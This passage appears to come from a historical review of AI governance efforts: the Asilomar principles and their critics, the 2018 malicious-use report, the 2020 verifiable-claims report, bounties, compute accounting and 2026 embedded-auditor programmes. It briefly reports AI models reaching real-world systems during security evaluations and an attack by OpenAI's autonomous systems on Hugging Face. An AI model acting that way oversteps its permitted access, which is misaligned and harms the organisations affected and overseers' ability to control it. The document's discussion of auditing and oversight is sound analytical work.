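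There is less evidence that the Asilomar list influenced other sets of principles. Blue and Hogan, though critics, write that it was among the first of its kind and helped set the agenda for later ones. They cite a comparison of such documents from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. But many lists of AI principles share words such as safety, privacy and transparency, which the Asilomar organisers had taken from earlier reports, so similar wording alone is weak evidence of influence.

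### Critics and the reply

Gizmodo made one of the first complaints, that the goal of "beneficial intelligence" was vague. Lin told its reporter that participants had talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but very little about what those values are. He added that an AI perfectly aligned with the wrong values could be a terrible technology or even a weapon.

The venue invited an unfavorable comparison with a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, discussed the dangers of combining DNA from different organisms. They assigned levels of risk to different experiments and matched safety precautions to each level. The US National Institutes of Health turned the results into guidelines for the research it funded, so a laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*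 says the AI conference "only has principles". The 2017 meeting produced no equivalent classification of AI experiments by risk, and no funding agency was prepared to enforce one.

Blue and Hogan make the most detailed academic case against the conference. They argue that it promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority, and so drew attention away from harms that researchers had already documented. They also argue that it shut out the public and let the industry write its own rules.

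The first charge is partly right. Two of the five main sessions dealt with human-level AI or superintelligence, but the principles also cover privacy, weapons and the distribution of wealth. Blue and Hogan overstate how one-sided the guest list was. They count Whittaker among the absent ethics scholars, although she appears in the group photograph, and they give the attendance as over 1,000, more than six times the real figure. They are right that Gebru and Buolamwini were not there.

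Their other two charges are stronger. People outside the conference could sign the principles but had no vote on them. The guests included Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, Musk of Tesla and Sam Altman of OpenAI, all of whom had an interest in how governments would treat AI. Blue and Hogan quote Paul Berg, the main organiser of the 1975 meeting, who warned in 2008 that it would be too late for this kind of self-regulation once corporate scientists dominated a field. Corporate scientists were well on the way to dominating AI by 2017.

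The organisers reply that they never meant the list to be final. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presents the principles as "aspirational goals" and material for "vigorous discussion". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the organisers, told Gizmodo that vagueness was a strength at such an early stage and that he hoped people would interpret the idea of beneficial AI in many ways. Lin argued that norms can shape behaviour without legal penalties, but he did not want to rely on them as the main defence.

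The institute did encourage some of that discussion. It published Weld's and Lin's reservations and opened a web page for debate on each principle, under rules set out in its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*. In November 2017 its podcast featured two researchers who study the social effects of technology, Andrew Maynard, who had been at Asilomar, and Jack Stilgoe. In that episode, *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), Maynard warned that too much attention to speculative existential risks could cause people to miss smaller, more immediate catastrophes. Stilgoe wanted democratic control over the direction of technology, not only expert advice about its risks.

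The claim that the principles were a starting point is sincere, but a starting point should lead to revisions. Gizmodo noted at the time that the list had no provision for updating or enforcing it. The institute still presents the same 23 principles, without the ranking Weld wanted or any mention of bias.

### What the institute convened next

The institute returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for a conference called Beneficial AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The titles of the two previous conferences had referred to AI more broadly. In March 2019 the institute held the Augmented Intelligence Summit, on steering the future of AI, in California. It has also run a workshop on value alignment and, in 2024, a series of "AI Safety Breakfasts" in Paris, with Russell and Bengio among the guests.

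Since 2023 the institute's open letters have reached far more people than its conferences. In March 2023, one letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources" and argued that nobody was doing so. The principle had offended almost nobody, but it became divisive as soon as the institute attached a specific demand to it. More than 31,000 people signed the letter. Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and two other ethics researchers, none of whom had been at Asilomar, publicly objected that it exaggerated what the systems could do and shifted responsibility away from the companies that built them.

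That October, the institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice called for three American policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. The institute's 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence drew more than 106,000 signatures, far more than the Asilomar principles did.

Autonomous weapons have remained a shared concern. In September 2026 the institute cosponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and others, where ministers and UN officials urged states to begin negotiating a treaty. Weld had criticised the AI Arms Race principle because each side in a race can blame the other. The call for a treaty gives the principle a more definite aim than it had in 2017.

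## The 2017 Oxford workshop and the report on malicious use of AI

Six weeks after the Asilomar conference, 36 people met in Oxford to discuss the narrower subject of how criminals, terrorists and oppressive governments might use AI. A year later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues turned the discussion into a report of about 100 pages, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

### The workshop

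Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired the workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", on 19 and 20 February 2017. Their institutes organised it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. It ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

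The first morning consisted of background talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, with an emphasis on risks that few people had studied. In the afternoon, small groups discussed possible misuses and then possible defences. Only some participants returned for the second day. They agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practical, and the vote shaped the report. Brundage, Avin and their co-authors later sent a draft to all participants and other experts, but not every participant endorsed the findings.

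The organisers wanted experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, but did not list AI ethics. Dario Amodei and Jaan Tallinn, who had also been at Asilomar, attended, as did the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson and safety researchers from DeepMind and Berkeley. Nobody who had organised the 2014 fairness workshop or the AI Now symposium is listed as a participant.

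### The authors

Sixteen of the report's 26 authors had attended the workshop, and the other ten joined afterwards. The table groups all 26 by the field closest to their own work or their employer's, though some placements are debatable.

| Closest field | Authors, by institution in 2018 |
|---|---|
| AI safety and existential risk (17) | Future of Humanity Institute: Brundage, Ben Garfinkel, Allan Dafoe, Carrick Flynn, Sebastian Farquhar, Clare Lyle, Owain Evans. Centre for the Study of Existential Risk: Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Simon Beard, Haydn Belfield. OpenAI: Jack Clark, Michael Page, Amodei. Open Philanthropy: Helen Toner. Stanford: Jacob Steinhardt. Louisville: Roman Yampolskiy |
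| Weapons, conflict and national security (5) | Center for a New American Security: Paul Scharre, Gregory Allen. Oxford, Arizona State and New America: Heather Roff. Yale: Rebecca Crootof. American University: Thomas Zeitzoff |
| Cybersecurity (2) | Endgame, a security company: Bobby Filar, Hyrum Anderson |
| AI ethics and digital rights (2) | Bath: Joanna Bryson. Electronic Frontier Foundation: Peter Eckersley |

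AI ethics was barely represented. Bryson had co-written a well-known 2017 paper showing that software trained on ordinary text picks up human prejudices. A generous count would add Roff, who writes on the ethics of autonomous weapons, to Bryson and Eckersley. The names are listed in order of contribution, with Eckersley fifth and Bryson 24th.

The workshop mainly brought together two separate communities, AI safety and security. Brundage and colleagues seem to have noticed the gap, since they list ethicists and civil society among those future discussions should include.

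### Threats and recommendations

The report defines malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of a person, a group or a society. Its central argument is that once a system can do a task cheaply, its owner can run many copies, so more people can afford an attack and each attacker can reach more victims. Brundage and colleagues call this the expansion of existing threats.

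They also expected new threats, because AI can do some things no human can and because AI systems have weaknesses of their own. Finally, they expected the typical attack to become more effective and more precisely targeted, because automation makes it less necessary for attackers to choose between a few carefully tailored attempts and many crude ones. They thought attacks would also become harder to trace.

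The report applies this argument to digital security (computers and networks), physical security (drones and other machines) and political security (surveillance, propaganda and deception). It then makes four recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses.
2. AI researchers should accept that their work is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. They should take this into account when choosing projects and contact the relevant people when they foresee a harmful application.
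3. The field should borrow good practice from older fields with similar problems, such as computer security.
4. A wider range of people should join the discussion, including businesses and the general public.

The first two respond to a vicious circle that worried people at the workshop. Officials who don't understand the technology may write bad rules. Researchers who fear bad rules, or damage to their field's reputation, may avoid talking about misuse, which leaves officials no better informed.

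### Proposals on openness

AI researchers usually publish their methods and often their code. Brundage and colleagues treat openness as a scale that runs from describing an achievement vaguely to releasing the code, the trained model and a tutorial. The more a team shares, the less skill others need to reproduce the result.

Pre-publication risk assessment means asking what would happen if a capability became widely available, then deciding how openly to publish the research. For example, a laboratory that has built software to imitate a particular person's voice might publish the general method but withhold the trained model. That would slow down fraudsters, but also researchers who want to build a detector.

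*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested studying two other arrangements. One was central access licensing, in which a provider offers a model through a service it controls and can limit how fast anyone uses it. Leading laboratories now offer their strongest models this way. In the other, a laboratory could share sensitive results only with organisations that meet agreed standards of security and ethics.

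"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" presented these ideas tentatively. It asked whether risk assessment might be premature and acknowledged the benefits of openness. It also warned companies not to cite misuse as an excuse for protecting themselves from competitors, and called for anyone who restricted publication to give their reasons publicly. It considered restrictions on code unlikely to work fully, because some people would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal the code. OpenAI, where three of the authors worked, put a version of these ideas into practice a year later with GPT-2.

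### What the authors left out

The report covers only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and only cases in which someone sets out to undermine someone else's security. These limits excluded the main subjects of both research communities. The report leaves out algorithmic bias, which it classes as unintentional and describes as having received more attention so far. It also leaves out accidents, the core of AI safety, as well as mass unemployment and the risk that competing developers would neglect safety.

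The point about attention was a reasonable basis for dividing up the work, but the focus on intent is harder for an ethics researcher to accept. Northpointe did not set out to harm anyone with COMPAS, its courtroom risk score, but a defendant wrongly labelled high risk could still lose his freedom. Much of AI ethics concerns courts, employers and companies that act lawfully and mean no harm, and the report contains little about them. Its pages on surveillance come closest to that work, though the authors were most concerned about authoritarian states.

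*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also sets aside the concentration of power, which some people at the workshop considered the biggest threat from AI. The report mentions their view only in its second appendix, in the discussion of central access licensing, where it explains the choice to focus on direct misuse rather than systemic threats. Because of the Chatham House rule, outsiders can't tell whether the objection came from ethics researchers, safety researchers or both.

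The location of that remark is revealing, because central access licensing would itself give a few providers more power. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged this and listed possible abuse by the providers among the drawbacks. But readers cannot weigh the proposal properly when its most serious side effect is outside the report's scope. The same problem affects defence, where they expected large technology companies to supply much of the cheap protection for ordinary people and noted that this would concentrate data and power further.

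The report's scope excluded less of what concerned safety researchers than of what concerned ethics researchers. Many of the proposed measures would also help to control far more capable systems. These include tracking the world's computing hardware, designing chips that prevent people from copying a trained model, and assessing research before publication. The conclusion also briefly discusses the period beyond five years, and powerful systems that anyone could direct toward a dangerous goal. The report offered ethics researchers privacy technology, protection for whistleblowers and ethics teaching for engineers, which are useful but are not the subjects on which their field had built its reputation.

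### Reception

The Future of Life Institute published a friendly summary, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, in which Cussins (2018) described the report as a sweeping survey. The general press was more excitable. Simonite (2018), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, called its catalogue of misuses "sometimes lurid" but took seriously the moral burden the report placed on researchers. Despite its headline, Vanian's (2018) *4 Things Everyone Should Fear About Artificial Intelligence and the Future* explained that the report's concerns were practical and did not include robots taking over the world.

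Thirty-six people met in Oxford, only 16 of them co-wrote the report, and several were lawyers or security specialists. Vice incorrectly reported that 26 leading AI researchers had met there to discuss "superhuman" AI. The report mentions programs that beat people at games such as Go, but it leaves the arrival of generally superhuman AI largely outside its scope.

Some critics thought the report itself encouraged hype. A blog post, *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018), complained that it described dangers as "plausible" without multiplying their probability by their impact, as security professionals do to rank risks. This criticism is largely correct. The report included a few comparisons, for example that people would be harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking, but no estimates of how likely any scenario was, so a government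 with a fixed budget could not use it to decide whether to spend the money on countering drones or propaganda.

In the University of Cambridge launch statement, Ó hÉigeartaigh had addressed the charge of hype. He conceded that hype had outstripped fact in AI for decades, but said this was no longer true. His answer defends the general claim that AI had become powerful, though it doesn't help anyone rank the scenarios.

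The columnist Kenan Malik raised the objection about secrecy in *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which also appeared in The Guardian as *Worry less about the march of the robots, more about techno panic* (2018). He preferred the report to apocalyptic warnings about superintelligence because it dealt with existing or nearly existing technology. But he feared that people would accept more state surveillance in exchange for safety, or agree to restrict some research findings to a select few, and he asked whether that might lead to a dystopia of its own. Malik also argued that fake news spreads mainly for social reasons, such as the loss of a shared public sphere, and that people had already learned from Photoshop to distrust pictures. An ethics researcher could have made much the same argument, and that would have improved the report.

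The report's caveats answer part of the objection, since it posed restricted sharing as a question for research and insisted on public reasons for any new limits. But it also recommended that people start experimenting with new models of openness where appropriate, so Malik was objecting to a real proposal. Eckersley instead emphasized security, telling E-Commerce Times that AI could make it better or worse and calling for massive new investment in securing computers. Unlike secrecy, better security still works after somebody else publishes the same discovery.

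### The forecast and the record to 2026

The five years after the report's publication ended in February 2023. In the Cambridge statement, Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke more loosely of the next five to ten years, which would extend the period to 2028. Neither figure is a clear deadline. The five-year limit applied to what the technology would be able to do, and the report says that some of its scenarios might never happen, so it is fairer to test the direction of its predictions than the date.

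The best recent evidence comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which in a 2025 assessment expected that by 2027 AI would increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. In September 2026, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Experts had still not seen one in early November (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

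Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Private security companies were tracking the same trend (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). By 1 December some were turning customers away because they lacked staff and time, although others disputed how general the problem was (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

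| Expectation in the 2018 report | NCSC's account in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will expand existing threats by lowering their cost | Attacks are faster, cheaper, more persistent and larger in scale |
| AI will introduce new threats | The attackers exploit no new weaknesses, and their tools give them no new capability |
| Attacks will be harder to trace | Defenders can easily detect the current tools, though future ones may be stealthier |
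| The long-term balance between attack and defence is uncertain | Attackers are likely to benefit more, at least in the short term |

The first prediction has held up very well. The title of the NCSC's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) could serve as a summary of it. The second has held up less well in this area so far. The third is still open, because detecting an attack does not establish who is behind it. The NCSC evidence covers only digital security, so it cannot be used to test the predictions about drones or propaganda.

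The report was right about the general mechanism but too early if it predicted a wave of such attacks by 2023. The warning was still useful. Martin quotes the NCSC's view that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, so organisations that had used the delay to fix old weaknesses would have been much safer.

The November attacks are also relevant to the debate about openness. Many of the attackers used software built for red teaming, in which an organisation lets security experts attack its systems to find weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues had strongly recommended red teaming, and had warned that both attackers and defenders can use tools for finding weaknesses. The attackers combined this software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Central access licensing cannot control the use of open models, and illegal resale makes it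 less effective for commercial ones.

Misuse and accidents have also become harder to tell apart. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems while their developers or outside testers were evaluating the models' security skills. The 2018 report would not have covered these incidents because nobody intended the harm. But most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, so protecting credentials from criminals also helps protect an organisation from a test that goes wrong.

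## The 2019 San Francisco workshop and the report on verifiable claims

Several of the Oxford proposals, such as assessing risks before publication, relied on AI companies to judge their own work and report on it honestly. In April 2019, participants at a workshop in San Francisco discussed how outsiders could check the companies' claims. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) recommended ten ways to make such checks easier.

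### Who attended and who wrote

AI ethics was better represented than in Oxford. The 35 listed participants came from universities, companies and civil society. Paul Christiano and Chris Olah worked on AI safety. Joshua Kroll and William Isaac were closer to AI ethics. Kroll had written about accountability for automated decisions, and Isaac had studied racial bias in predictive policing. Peter Eckersley, Jingying Yang and Lisa Dyer came from the Partnership on AI.

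Only 14 of the workshop's 35 participants were among the report's 59 authors, who came from 30 institutions. Ten authors worked at OpenAI, more than at any other institution. Experts drafted the parts they knew about, and five lead authors managed the writing and revision. Outside reviewers commented on particular parts, but the report as a whole was not formally peer reviewed, and most authors did not necessarily endorse all of it.

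Brundage and colleagues were unusually open about who was missing from the workshop. Fewer than a third of the participants were women, and none were trans or non-binary. People of colour were under-represented, especially women of colour, even though many women of colour were experts on the subject. Brundage and colleagues also wished they had invited more people with disabilities, more people from low-income communities, and people from more countries and with a wider range of political views and religions.

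They then recruited authors with other expertise, and when gaps remained they narrowed the subject from trust in AI development to verifiable claims. This was honest, but it largely left out subjects that the missing participants might well have raised. The report says a developer's trustworthiness also depends on its values, on whether it involves affected communities in its decisions, and on whether people it harms can seek redress, but it gives these subjects little attention.

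Ten of the 59 authors had also worked on the 2018 report on malicious use, which had 26 authors: Brundage, Avin, Haydn Belfield, Jack Clark, Allan Dafoe, Eckersley, Carrick Flynn, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Paul Scharre and Helen Toner. Three more of the 26, Ben Garfinkel, Rebecca Crootof and Heather Roff, commented on drafts of the later report. Eight of the ten belonged to the AI safety community, and Joanna Bryson, who had represented AI ethics alongside Eckersley in 2018, did not return. Brundage, Avin and Belfield were among the five lead authors in 2020, so one network connected the two projects, but the second project brought in many more people from outside it.

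### What makes a claim verifiable

A verifiable claim is a statement about an AI system or its developer that is precise enough for outsiders to check against evidence. Evidence must be able to count against the claim, though it need not be conclusive. For example, "We delete voice recordings after 30 days" is verifiable because an inspector could disprove it by finding an older recording, whereas "We act in the interests of society" is too vague to check because almost any conduct fits it.

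The idea of verifiable claims addressed a concern in each community. Critics of the industry, many of them in AI ethics, accused companies of "ethics washing", or publishing admirable principles without following them. More than 80 organisations had published AI principles by then. Some safety researchers feared a race in which developers would neglect safety because they could not tell whether their rivals were doing the same. If outsiders can check a company's promises, critics can expose the ones it doesn't keep, and competitors have less reason to assume it is neglecting safety.

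The ten recommendations fall under three headings. The last column of the table is a rough judgement based on the precedents and research the report cites.

| Heading | Mechanism | Recommendation | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | A coalition should study how to conduct and fund audits | Finance and aviation; fairness research on internal audits |
| | Red teaming | Developers should search their own systems for weaknesses and share their methods | Computer security |
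| | Bias and safety bounties | Developers should try paying outsiders who find flaws | Computer security; fairness and AI safety research |
| | Sharing incidents | Developers should share more about failures | Cybersecurity and nuclear power |
| Software | Audit trails | Standards bodies should decide what records safety-critical systems must keep | Safety engineering; fairness research on documentation |
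| | Interpretability | Developers and funders should support research into how models reach their results | Machine learning research, including work in both communities |
| | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should share tools and test them against common standards | Cryptography and privacy research |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and academia should build security features into AI chips | Computer security |
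| | Precise measurement of computing power | At least one laboratory should account for a single project in great detail | Computer systems research |
| | Computing power for academics | Governments should fund much more of it | Science and AI policy |

Fairness research contributed most to audits, bounties and record-keeping. The section on audit trails cites the Partnership on AI's ABOUT ML documentation project, and the section on auditing cites work by Deborah Raji and others on how companies can audit themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* supplied examples of properties that a safety bounty could test. But at least half the list came mainly from computer security and older branches of engineering. This probably made agreement easier, because neither community had to adopt the other's methods.

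### Checking a claim about privacy

Brundage and colleagues used a method called Claims, Arguments, and Evidence, borrowed from the aviation, nuclear and defence industries, to connect claims with evidence. A claim is a statement about a property of a system, evidence is material such as test results or design documents, and an argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. A supporting claim without justification counts only as an assumption.

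Suppose a company sells a phone keyboard that learns to predict what people will type, and says, "This system protects its users' privacy." That claim is too vague to check, so an auditor would divide it into narrower ones. The keyboard is invented, but the report discusses all three techniques in the table.

| Narrower claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Messages stay on the phone | With federated learning, each phone trains on its own messages and sends back only changes to the model | The app's code; records of what phones transmit |
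| Nobody can recover a person's messages from the finished model | With differential privacy, random noise limits how much any one person's data can affect the model | The noise settings; failed attempts to recover planted sentences |
| The company is running the software that the auditor inspected | With remote attestation, a secret key signs a record of the software in use | The signed records |

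A survey about illegal drugs shows how the noise works. Each of 1,000 workers secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully. Those who get tails toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If 300 workers say yes, about 250 of those answers come from the second toss. The other 50 come from the 500 or so who answered truthfully, so about 10 percent of the workers have used drugs.

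The employer learns the total but can't be sure whether any particular worker has used drugs. A worker who has used drugs has a 75 percent chance of saying yes, and one who hasn't has a 25 percent chance, so a worker who has used drugs is three times as likely to say yes. Differential privacy limits this ratio to *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. In the survey, ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

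Even if all the evidence is good, the company has shown less than its slogan suggests. Differential privacy limits what people can learn about whether someone's messages were in the training data. It doesn't stop them from learning from the model that people in a certain job often have a certain illness, which could expose someone in that job who never used the keyboard. The company might also keep copies of the messages in a backup service that the three claims don't cover. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged the general problem, which is that narrow properties are easier to verify but the public usually cares more about broad ones.

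### Bias and safety bounties

Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws privately instead of publishing or selling them. Brundage and colleagues proposed similar payments for reports of biased or unsafe behaviour in AI systems. Until then, journalists, academics and campaigners had found many of these problems without payment from the developers. For example, researchers discovered racial bias in a healthcare algorithm that affected millions of patients.

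A company running a bounty has to set payments according to the severity of a flaw, judge the submissions, decide when to make them public, and fix what it can. Bias is harder to handle than an ordinary software bug because there may be no quick fix. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development: Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims* suggests that a company might still pay for the information, since the company could at least warn users.

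It is also harder to agree on what counts as a flaw. ProPublica and the vendor of COMPAS, a risk score used in courts, disagreed about whether the software was biased. If the vendor had offered a bounty for finding such flaws, it would have decided whether to pay ProPublica.

The best-known bias bounty took place in the summer of 2021, when Twitter invited people to look for harms in the software it had used to crop photographs. The top prize was $3,500. The winner showed that the software tended to favor faces that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Rumman Chowdhury, who had commented on a draft of the 2020 report, led the Twitter team that ran the contest. Twitter laid off most of that team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company.

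The leading AI laboratories have put more money into safety bounties. OpenAI's general bug bounty, launched in 2023, covered security flaws but excluded its models' outputs. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were each offering up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a set of dangerous questions. Such a bounty is relatively easy to judge, because the company chooses the questions in advance and can see whether the model answered them. That may be one reason bounties for jailbreaks have done better than bounties for bias. Companies are also likely to be less embarrassed to pay for a jailbreak that took hard work to find than for proof that their product discriminates in ordinary use.

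### Measuring computing power

The amount of computing power used to develop a model gives a rough idea of its cost and who could reproduce it. In 2020 there was no standard way to report this amount. A simple estimate multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran, and the share of their capacity in use.

Suppose 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, run for 30 days. At full capacity they would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, but at 40 percent of capacity they would perform about 1.0 × 10^24. Two honest laboratories could therefore report figures that differ by a factor of 2.5 if one reported the chips' maximum capacity and the other reported the operations actually performed.

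Other choices matter even more. If the team started from an existing model that had taken 5 × 10^24 operations to train, including those operations makes the total six times as large. The team must also decide whether to count failed runs and how to add up operations of different numerical precision, since an 8-bit operation needs less hardware than a 64-bit one.

Better measurement would help auditors as well as researchers. If the company in the example owns 10,000 chips and reports only this project, an auditor can ask what the other 9,000 were used for. Brundage and colleagues thought such a gap could reveal undisclosed projects. But they were unsure whether a common standard was feasible. They asked only for a detailed trial by at least one laboratory, and did not want to make comprehensive reporting compulsory.

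Voluntary reporting has since become less common at the leading companies. OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, published a month after the report, stated how much computing power the training had taken, but the company's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) gave information about computing power as an example of what the company could not share publicly for commercial reasons.

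Meanwhile, governments have found more uses for the figure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so a developer near that threshold has to estimate the number. Accurate measurement therefore matters more than it did in 2020, even though the public sees less of the result. An auditor with access to a company's records could check the figure without publishing it.

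### Third-party auditing

When a company has good reasons to keep its training data or security measures secret, an independent auditor can examine them in confidence and publish a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues described four possible arrangements: a body with government-backed power to punish companies, audits within government, audits by private experts, and internal audits with published results. Auditors might check how well a system protects privacy, where its data and labour come from, or whether a search engine is biased.

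The report left open who should pay. One possibility was a "regulatory market", in which a government sets a goal, such as a certain level of safety, and private organisations compete to provide the detailed oversight.

When the report came out, OpenAI said it would look to adopt several of the ten mechanisms. But more than five years later, auditing was still weak across the industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that as of December 2025 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts. Most assessments covered a system at a single moment, although companies often changed their systems afterwards. Some of the testing was clearly useful, though, as government institutes in Britain and the United States had found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

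*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best existing practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access to private information and a wider look at the company. The highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

Seven people who wrote the 2020 report also signed the 2026 paper, which focuses more on AI safety. The 2020 report gave fairness the same status as safety, security and privacy, while the 2026 paper covers four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Bias no longer has its own category, though a biased decision might count as unintended behaviour.

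### Evaluators inside the companies

Auditing advanced quickly in autumn 2026. In September Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise that month, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR has six people in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish.

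OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot covering OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other staff and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

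The rule about conversations seems especially unwise. An employee who has noticed something wrong is one of the most useful sources an auditor can have, but is unlikely to come forward if the employer has to be told.

Access also has to produce evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. In the terms of the 2020 report, six weeks inside a company is not an argument that its models are safe. The assessors still have to show why the tests they examined bear on the claim. This is becoming harder, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

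### Who controls the checks

All these arrangements are voluntary, so the companies decide who may check them and on what terms. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

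Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those people. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have faced attacks over close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. The auditing paper's list of authors shows how small the field is. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of OpenAI's four assessors, helped write it, and Charlotte Stix of Apollo also signed the 2020 report. These people have rare expertise, but they are proposing standards for work that their own organisations do.

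Evaluators also depend on developers for money. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture, which will also evaluate Anthropic's models, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. They recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and an official body to supervise the auditors.

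The voluntary programmes still have some value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors and noted that the company had admitted them voluntarily, although he thought it had fallen short of Altman's promise. METR has published findings that caused concern about a company it works with, including a November report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up developing new models. A company that ended such an arrangement after a bad report would attract suspicion, but the risk of suspicion is a weaker restraint than a legal duty, and it has no effect on a developer that never invited an auditor.

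"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) had anticipated part of this objection in its conclusion. It warned that a developer might face no consequences even after someone proved its claim false, because the people harmed, often from marginalised communities, may lack the political power to resist. PATTERN, the risk score for federal prisoners, was still in use almost two years after researchers and civil rights groups published their objections. Brundage and colleagues therefore wanted regulation to make developers provide evidence for their important claims and to limit the use of AI where adequate safeguards did not exist.

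## Early workshops on ethics, fairness and safety, 2017 to 2019

The Oxford and San Francisco workshops each led to a long report about a year later. Four smaller meetings from the same period lasted about a day each and produced much less. Their organisers tried quite different ways of bringing ethics, fairness and safety together, and two of the meetings merit close comparison.

### The ethics of value alignment

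In December 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which had hosted the Asilomar conference that January, held a workshop on value alignment in Long Beach, California. Its partners were the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. Perry (2017) complained in *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop* that technical researchers had mostly discussed value alignment among themselves and had largely ignored whose values a system should follow and who gets to decide.

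The workshop had three sessions, each with a few very short talks followed by a moderated discussion. The first session was about near-term problems, including discrimination, privacy and accountability. The second was about what values a superintelligence should have, and the third was about who should choose an AI system's values and who should decide when values conflict.

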